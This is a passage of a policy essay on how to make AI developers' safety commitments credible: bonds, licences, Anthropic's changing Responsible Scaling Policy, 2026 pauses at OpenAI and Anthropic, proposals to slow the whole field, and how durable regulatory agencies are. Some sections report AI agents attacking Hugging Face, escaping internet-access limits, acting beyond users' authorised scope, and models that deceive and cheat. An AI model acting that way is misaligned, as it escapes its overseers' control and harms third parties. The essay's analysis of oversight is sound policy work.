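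Large bonds are expensive even for an honest developer. At a financing cost of 5 per cent, a $10 billion bond costs $500 million a year, which an established company might afford but a new one could not. A 2 per cent yearly chance of losing the bond by mistake adds an expected $200 million a year. And G, the gain from breaking the commitment, may be larger than any bond a company could raise if companies expect the winner of a race to dominate the industry.

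Governments could also use licences, liability or insurance.

| Device | What the developer can lose | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bond | A fixed sum, even if nobody is harmed | Ties up a great deal of money if breaches are hard to detect |
| Licence | Permission to train or release models | The regulator may be afraid to withdraw it |
| Liability | Damages, after somebody is harmed | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
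| Insurance | Cheap cover, or any cover at all | Insurers cap their losses and have no past catastrophes to price from |

Liability is a weak deterrent when a catastrophe would do more damage than the developer could pay for, and it could not be enforced at all after an extinction. Suppose that ignoring a trigger earns a developer $5 billion but raises the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain. But if the developer has only $100 billion in assets, it cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and it still comes out $4 billion ahead.

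Insurance is limited by the same cap. An insurer that covered the developer for up to $100 billion would need to raise the premium by about $1 billion for the extra risk, which is again less than the gain. But with insurance, the developer pays before anyone is hurt, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

A licence can put much more at stake. If a year's suspension would cost the developer $20 billion in profit, a 50 per cent chance of suspension outweighs a gain of $5 billion. The regulator can also refuse permission before any breach occurs, although it still has to detect unlicensed training. But the regulator may face time inconsistency too. Once hospitals, banks and government departments depend on a developer's models, suspending the company would also harm them, and the company knows it. The threat is more believable if the regulator suspends only the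 training and release of new models and lets existing services continue.

Licences and liability can work together. Licences are meant to prevent the worst outcomes, and liability covers harms that a company can afford to repair. Bonds suit narrower promises, such as a promise to stop one training run, where a judge can check the facts quickly.

### What companies promised, and what happened to the promises

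In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own compliance, and the document contains no penalty for breaking the promise.

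Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months earlier, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind.

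The rule influenced at least one decision. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer be confident that its newest model was below the threshold for helping with chemical and biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter protections its policy required. Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the rule with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. This is a company's account of its own success, but the filters exist and other companies have built similar ones. The decision was a fairly easy test of the rule, because Anthropic could meet the requirement alone and at a reasonable cost.

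Anthropic had already begun to loosen the details. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company dropped tests fixed in advance and doubled one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. In the same month that it activated the stricter protections, it narrowed their security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change. For example, it argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of outside users and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal a model. That may well be correct, but Anthropic was free to rewrite the standard it had to meet.

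In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic's main argument is that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the others will no longer be able to do useful safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

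The accompanying post adds three practical reasons. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and by the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the later requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone. RAND describes its highest security level, designed to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

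Only part of this is time inconsistency. Anthropic learned that tests are a poor way to tell when a threshold has been crossed, and planned adaptation calls for changing rules in response to evidence. Competition is a different kind of reason, because it was foreseeable in 2023. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

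Version 3.0 kept two narrower promises to delay. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

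Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case and may be a common one. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only about 41 per cent. Anthropic would reply that pausing would not make the careless rival any safer. This argument is more convincing for a company in third place than for the leader, whose progress gives the others a reason to speed up.

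*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on thezvi's widely read blog, reports that many outsiders regarded the change as a broken commitment and that some concluded such promises from AI companies are worthless. The damage to Anthropic's business seems to have been limited, which made reputation a weak substitute for a bond. Seven months later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

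Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains easy to change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. By 8 July 2026, the changelog listed four revisions since February. A waiting period would make the commitment firmer while still allowing changes. For instance, a company could agree to delay any relaxation by six months but apply stricter rules immediately.

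### The pauses of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI did slow down in 2026, mostly without a published rule that told them to.

| Date | Decision | What drove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | OpenAI stops work on its Astra model that lacks stricter controls | Prior rule, applied as a precaution |
| August | OpenAI pauses one kind of training for two weeks and delays its largest run | Judgement, after an incident and the early Astra results |
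| August | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments for several weeks | Judgement, after incidents |
| September | OpenAI pauses most training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Judgement, after an incident |
| September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement, based on internal tests |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Judgement, with no incident |
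| November | Anthropic postpones the general release of new frontier models | Judgement, based on its own standards |

The first decision comes closest to a working if-then commitment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out from early tests that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber security. At that level, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped the work that did not meet this requirement without waiting to confirm whether Astra had reached that level.

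On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The release does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its rule, because the framework allows such models with safeguards. OpenAI had also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra first. But OpenAI decided which safeguards were sufficient, so no independent body determined whether it had met its commitment.

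OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the wider slowdown in August to the early Astra results and to an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The framework was part of the reason for the slowdown, but managers chose what to stop and for how long.

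OpenAI imposed a broader pause in September after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

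Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's August measures. Unlike those measures, the November delay did not follow an incident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls the delay a proactive step in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* and says the company will extend it past January if it is not satisfied with its progress. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the postponed models had not met the standards Anthropic thought necessary for more capable systems. The company had released two other new models on 9 November.

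These decisions count against the most cynical view, that a company will never give up an advantage unless forced to. Judgement also let managers respond to events that no policy covered. Most published thresholds describe what a model can do, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was what it did without permission. Better commitments would include triggers based on behaviour. For example, a developer could promise that if a model leaves its permitted network twice, all its tool use will stop until an outside evaluator agrees that the fault is fixed.

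Relying on judgement is a weakness because managers can end a pause as freely as they began it. OpenAI promised to resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic when it was satisfied. Outsiders cannot check either condition. The announced pauses were also short, from two weeks to at least six, so they barely show whether a company would wait a year while a rival overtook it.

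### Slowing the whole field

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that the entire industry should slow down. He linked to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and used the same phrase for his goal. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause were mistaken because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. He also worries that AI now speeds up AI research, which leaves less time for safety work between models.

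His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help, because agreements between competitors to hold back can break competition law. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

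Embedded evaluators would mainly make detecting a breach more likely, but they cannot do this fully without the access they were promised. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but giving them less than full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Other developers were divided. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among Amodei's supporters. Musk's support was qualified. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary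 and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, which suggests he thinks each company's own judgement is enough.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could decide whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met, but a company could ignore the findings if there were no penalty.

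Two months later, Amodei (2026) asked for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would set limits tied to capability and a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied, and American states could pass stricter laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for the capability thresholds, and that he presents Anthropic's own steps as experiments, which the company could therefore abandon.

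The speed limit, the most concrete part of the proposal, would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through at most about four such generations a year, however fast its AI worked. Anthropic's voluntary version has a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26. Developers could weaken either version by improving their models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable", so a regulator would need to add the steps together.

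On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety improves, but they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

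Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between developers, whereas Amodei wants the government to set and enforce the limits. His proposal is a stronger commitment because the government would have the power to stop a company, though Congress would have to pass it first.

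### Rivals, lost benefits and concentrated power

The usual objection to a slowdown is that rivals will use the time to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. If the American companies slowed together, they would keep their positions relative to one another and lose only that smaller share of their lead over China.

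If everyone agreed to slow down, no one would need to fear falling behind, but the temptation to cheat could grow, because a company that secretly continued could gain a large lead. A joint slowdown would therefore need better inspection than a unilateral one, and perhaps larger penalties. Amodei proposes responding to competition from China by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting American models from theft and copying. These measures could lengthen America's lead, though nobody can say in advance by how much.

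Amodei takes the lost benefits seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But a pause in training sacrifices fewer benefits than a ban on AI, because doctors and scientists can still use existing models. The benefits that are still lost have to be weighed against what developers do with the time. Anthropic reports moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems. This is some evidence of effort, but the number of problems does not measure how serious they were.

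The strongest doubts concern who would hold the power to slow AI development. Karpf thinks a company preparing to sell its shares should not be trusted to set the pace for its competitors. He calls the current race a recipe for the worst outcomes and wants public regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the regulator as well. He objects, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei worries about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also objects that rules written for rich companies will protect them from newcomers.

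Some politicians think the proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might keep developing AI. thezvi asks him to say whether he would support a stop that included every relevant country, because his answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals.

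A ban would depend even more on the judgment of the official who decides which systems are too powerful. Le Pogam's worry is a good reason to limit a regulator's power to stop a company, but it does not show that companies should keep that power. A stop order could expire after 60 days unless the regulator presented its evidence to a court. The same trigger could apply to every developer, including those that helped to write the law. A developer could try to withhold its records until the order expired, so the 60 days should start only when the evaluators have full access.

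## Making institutions last and weigh the distant future

A power to stop an AI company is useless if the office that holds it has closed or lost its staff by the time the power is needed. A government has to fund the office through years in which nothing happens, and later governments that did not create it have to keep funding it, both of which elected politicians find difficult.

### Why governments underprepare

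Natural disasters provide the best evidence on how voters treat preparation, because they happen often enough to study statistically. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and votes in more than 3,000 American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparation.

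Voters rewarded only the relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar of it prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. Later cycles benefit too. Healy and Malhotra allow for 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, which over four years come to factors of about 1.17 and 1.26, so the total value of a dollar is

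$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The standard error of the underlying estimate implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $3 to $28, and preparation still looks like good value at the bottom of that range. The next dollar would probably do less good than the average one, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

The data don't support the idea that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness because they have short memories. Healy and Malhotra found that relief had about the same effect on votes whether they counted the last year before an election or the last three. Preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term also won no votes. Votes depended instead on who got the money. Relief gained votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris.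 Nearly all preparedness spending provides shared benefits, as would nearly everything a government could do to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Later research suggests that voters are not hostile to preparation. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they lacked experience of disasters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper arguing that legislators underestimate how much voters want preparedness. Politicians might therefore gain from explaining the benefits, but people who favour preparation in principle may still vote on other issues.

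American voters care about AI at the moment. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll in November 2026 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. However, the poll result combines AI with data centres, which people can see nearby and which use local electricity and water, so this is weak evidence that people would reward a politician for preventing a catastrophe.

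A catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to campaign on. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts such events with the tragedy of the commons, in which many users deplete a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishing communities can see the catch fall and agree on limits, but nobody can learn from experience how to handle a rare global catastrophe. Wiener thinks this is a better argument for early precaution than uncertainty is. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of one of his lectures, lists some of the causes: people neglect events they can't easily call to mind, they grow numb to very large numbers of victims, and the law deters too weakly. The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but experts worry more about these rare ones. A politician who follows public concern will therefore do too little, and one who follows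 the experts may look alarmist.

John and MacAskill note in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead and that official estimates of a law's financial effects rarely go beyond a decade. They add that time inconsistency weakens public support for long-term programmes, because voters have good reason to oppose one if they expect the next government to divert its money.

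### How often governments abolish agencies

People often assume that a government agency, once created, lasts forever. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested this on 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of that period. (That is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's own text has 62.)

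Successors took over the work of many of these agencies. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, it moved the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis also left out advisory bodies and research institutions, and an AI testing centre may be more like those than like a regulator. The 59 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide to an AI agency's prospects.

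The effect of elections on agency survival is probably more relevant. A US agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk more than tripled when control of both Congress and the White House passed from one party to the other. Good performance may offer little protection. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others, but ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created.

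### What makes an agency harder to close

Some legal features seem to help agencies last. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) estimated how several of these features affected an agency's chance of surviving 50 years.

| Feature | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years |
| --- | --- |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | About 60%, compared with 20% without |
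| Fixed terms for the agency's heads | About 35%, compared with 25% |
| A limit on members from any one party | More than twice as high as without |
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than by executive action |

The oldest agencies in the data were about 50 years old, so these figures are projections from a statistical model. The effect of fixed terms is the least certain. Congress may also give the strongest protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters. Lewis accounted for the type of work each agency did and for whether one party controlled the government when it began, but he had no direct measure of an agency's support.

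A statute makes an office harder to abolish. A president can create an office by executive order in a day, and the next president can abolish it just as quickly. To repeal a statute, opponents need a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The drawback is that supporters need the same majorities to pass it.

Staggered terms expire in different years, so no president can replace a whole board at once. Longer terms limit each president's influence more. If an AI board has five members with five-year terms, and one seat falls vacant each year, a president fills four of the five seats in a four-year term. If the members have ten-year terms and a seat falls vacant every two years, the president fills only two. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have staggered 14-year terms, with one expiring every two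 years, though resignations create extra vacancies.

Even so, fixed terms don't guarantee independence. Lewis cites research finding that presidents needed only about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments. The protection also depends on the courts. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their legal challenges continued, although it described the Federal Reserve as a special case.

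Judging by the table, control of the budget may matter more than control of appointments. A government that doesn't want the embarrassment of abolishing an agency can underfund it instead. The Federal Reserve's board does not have to submit its budget to the White House. The FAA, the aviation regulator, sends its request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what it asked for before the president's staff cut it. An AI regulator could adopt the FAA's arrangement without any new source of money. A levy on AI developers would give it more independence, but its income would then grow with the industry, which might make it reluctant to slow the industry down. Legislators would also lose the chance to question the regulator at yearly budget hearings.

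None of this protects an agency from the legislature itself. The Office of Technology Assessment began advising Congress on science and technology in 1972. It was part of the legislative branch and outside the normal White House budget review. Congress abolished it in 1995 despite evidence that its work was useful. John and MacAskill cite a survey in which 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and an analysis that credits its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

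Finally, a law can require an agency to publish its findings by a fixed date and require ministers to answer them. Outsiders will then notice when a report fails to appear, though the law won't prevent the agency from being closed. An agency that publishes only by habit can stop without breaking any rule.

### The AI offices so far

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, remained, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

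It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre can test models that developers agree to share, but it can't demand a model or block a release.

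Its British counterpart also changed its name in February 2025, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It has a much larger budget and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it also has no statutory powers and so depends on developers' consent. A new name is a poor measure of decline, and Lewis did not count renamed agencies as ended. The US centre's loss of regular publications and stable leadership is more serious, because outsiders can no longer tell what it has found or whether anyone has acted on its findings.

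Some members of Congress want to give the American centre a legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to do this, written by the Republican Jay Obernolte. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) put the proposed funding at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and said Republicans hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. That would be ten times the present budget, but the bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

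Securing a statute may require major concessions. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and allow the federal government to override state AI laws for three years. Supporters of strict controls might have to accept weaker state laws in return for a more durable federal centre that can only run tests.

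*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, while a Republican remains president. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of ending was about half as high under divided government, because its defenders were more likely to control one of the branches. This does little to protect a centre that has no statute, since the president's own officials can reorganise it without Congress. Divided government also makes it harder to pass one, as Crowell & Moring point out.

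### How far the comparison with central banks goes

Central banks are the usual model for an independent regulator. A politician who controls interest rates may cut them before an election and leave the inflation to a successor, so many countries let an independent bank set them. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation and no measurable loss of growth or employment. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, because a public that hates inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation.

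An AI regulator would face a similar temptation to favour the short term, but two differences would make its independence harder to sustain. A central bank sees new price figures every month and can tell within a few years whether its policy worked. If no catastrophe happens, an AI regulator can't tell from that alone whether its restrictions prevented one or were pointless. Interest rates also affect almost everyone a little, whereas an order to stop a training run could cost one very rich company billions of dollars and give it a strong reason to fight back.

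AI regulators differ from central banks mainly in lacking an agreed goal. Most people agree that inflation should be low, and some governments give their central bank a numerical target, but there is no such agreement on the acceptable level of risk from AI. The comparison therefore supports independence for AI regulators only on narrow questions, such as whether a model has passed a test.

### Four proposals for representing future people

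All the devices described so far protect a body from the next government, but they don't make it consider the interests of people who will live a century from now. John and MacAskill propose four reforms to do that, though they regard only the first three as ready to use.

The first is government research institutes that report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. They would choose their own subjects, and the legislature might be required to read and answer their reports. John and MacAskill credit an existing example, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, with making the civil service more willing to consider unlikely but extreme events.

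They also propose futures assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve full time for about two years on a salary similar to a legislator's and could call in experts. The model is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016, whose recommendations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion.

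Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental assessments that many governments already require. Anyone who proposed a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish an estimate of those effects. A House of Lords bill that did not become law would have required British public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. Legislators who made a harmful proposal could face only embarrassment, or they could be required to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

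The most radical proposal is a second legislative chamber devoted to future people, which would have to approve every law. Its members would be citizens and experts chosen at random. Decades later, their successors might set these members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out. John and MacAskill call this idea speculative and would not expect such a powerful body to survive in today's politics.

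The physicist Jess Riedel criticised the paper for neglecting public choice, the study of how officials and interest groups pursue their own ends through public institutions. He asked what would stop interest groups from capturing the research institutes, and why universities could not do the same work. John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb and need a trusted body to sift it. To prevent capture, professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and the institutes' leaders could change often. This would only partly work in AI, because many of the best-qualified researchers work for developers or hope to.

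Riedel also doubted that assembly members would serve future people just because they were told to. John conceded that the assembly has no strong mechanism to make them do so. It is meant to free people who already care somewhat about the future from obstacles such as elections and party donors. That is a reasonable answer for AI, since many of the feared harms could happen within the members' own lifetimes, so they would not need to be especially altruistic. Another worry is that randomly chosen citizens know less than experts and may follow whoever speaks best.

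His objection to impact statements is the strongest. Opponents of a project already use environmental assessments to delay it for reasons unrelated to the environment, and they could do the same with posterity statements. People can check an environmental forecast within a few years, but nobody can check a forecast for 2126. John called this the trickiest of the criticisms and suggested that an independent institute should write the statements. A government could also limit them to a single question, whether a proposal would make some serious harm irreversible, which would give opponents fewer grounds for delay.

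### What happened to offices for the future

A few countries have set up bodies with a similar purpose, and their histories differ widely.

| Body | What it can do, or could do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Responds to a government report on the future once in each parliamentary term; seldom handles bills | Began as a temporary committee in 1993 and became permanent in 2000 |
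| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations that they must answer publicly | In office since 2016 under an act of 2015 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills, which could delay them | Lasted from 2001 to 2006, when parliament did not appoint a successor |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | Investigated complaints and pressed authorities to stop environmental damage | A separate office from 2008 to 2012, then a deputy within a general ombudsman's office |

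John and MacAskill conclude from the Israeli and Hungarian cases that offices with decisive powers are too partisan to survive a change of government. The four cases in the table fit that conclusion but are too few to establish it. Hungary merged several ombudsmen at the same time under a new constitution, so this one's powers may not have been the reason it was merged. The Finnish committee has another advantage because its members are members of parliament. Parliament therefore has no outside rival to resent, and the members take what they learn into other committees.

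Survival is also a poor measure of influence, since a body may last because it is easy to ignore. The best-known Welsh success is the 2019 cancellation of a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the road's cost and its effect on the environment, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition. Still, a public body in Wales has to explain why if it rejects her office's advice, while no AI developer has to explain ignoring a warning from the British or American testing centres.

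International commitments are weaker still. In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised to take the interests of future people into account. It is not legally binding, and they plan to review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The European Union has had a commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness since December 2024 and plans a strategy on the subject for 2026. Campaigners can use such texts to embarrass a government, but neither gives anyone authority over an AI company.

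### Two experiments

Real institutions differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, so some researchers have tested the underlying ideas in games played for money. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues gave groups of five people a shared pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the total taken was 50 or less; otherwise, later groups got nothing.

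When each person decided alone, the groups nearly always used up the pool within a few generations. Most people were willing to restrain themselves, but a greedy minority took too much. For example, if three people take 10 units each and two take 20, the total is 70, which is too much for the pool to refill. In another version, everyone voted on an amount and each person received the median vote. With the same five choices, the median is 10, so the total is 50 and the pool refills. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool, but voting failed when the result did not bind everyone.

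The experiment supports binding rules over voluntary pledges by AI developers. But its players knew exactly how much was too much, which AI regulators don't know. The result also depended on a majority that was willing to give something up, and if most voters undervalue the future, a binding vote will commit everyone to their mistake.

In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested the effect of having a spokesperson for the future. Groups of three chose between two options, one of which paid them more but left less for later groups. In some groups, one member was asked to represent those later groups. Of the groups with a representative, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of those without one.

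That is a large effect for such a simple change. It may be smaller in politics, where a representative of the future would be one voice among hundreds and face paid lobbyists. Some players may also have taken the special role as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. A real AI board could easily try the idea by giving one member this role for a year and recording how often the board changed a decision in response.

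### Independence, wrong mandates and speed

Insulating an agency from politics is less appealing to whoever has to run the government. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman argued that an independent commission should regulate American waterways, so that transport would not become a "political football". As president in the 1940s, he found transport policy incoherent and unresponsive, and came to support a single department under his own control. Lewis uses this story to show how durable agencies accumulate until elected leaders can no longer coordinate them. Dividing responsibility for AI among such agencies would be especially hard because AI affects defence, health, energy and employment at once.

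A government can limit this drawback by giving the agency independence only to run tests, publish results and order short suspensions. Ministers who wanted to overrule a test result would have to do so publicly and give their reasons, so voters would know whom to blame.

A durable institution can also preserve a mistake. In 1938 Congress gave what became the Civil Aeronautics Board control over airline fares and routes. By the 1970s economists of both parties thought that these controls mainly protected airlines from competition, but the board did not close until 1985. An AI law could go wrong similarly if it tied an agency to one measure, such as training compute, and had no review clause.

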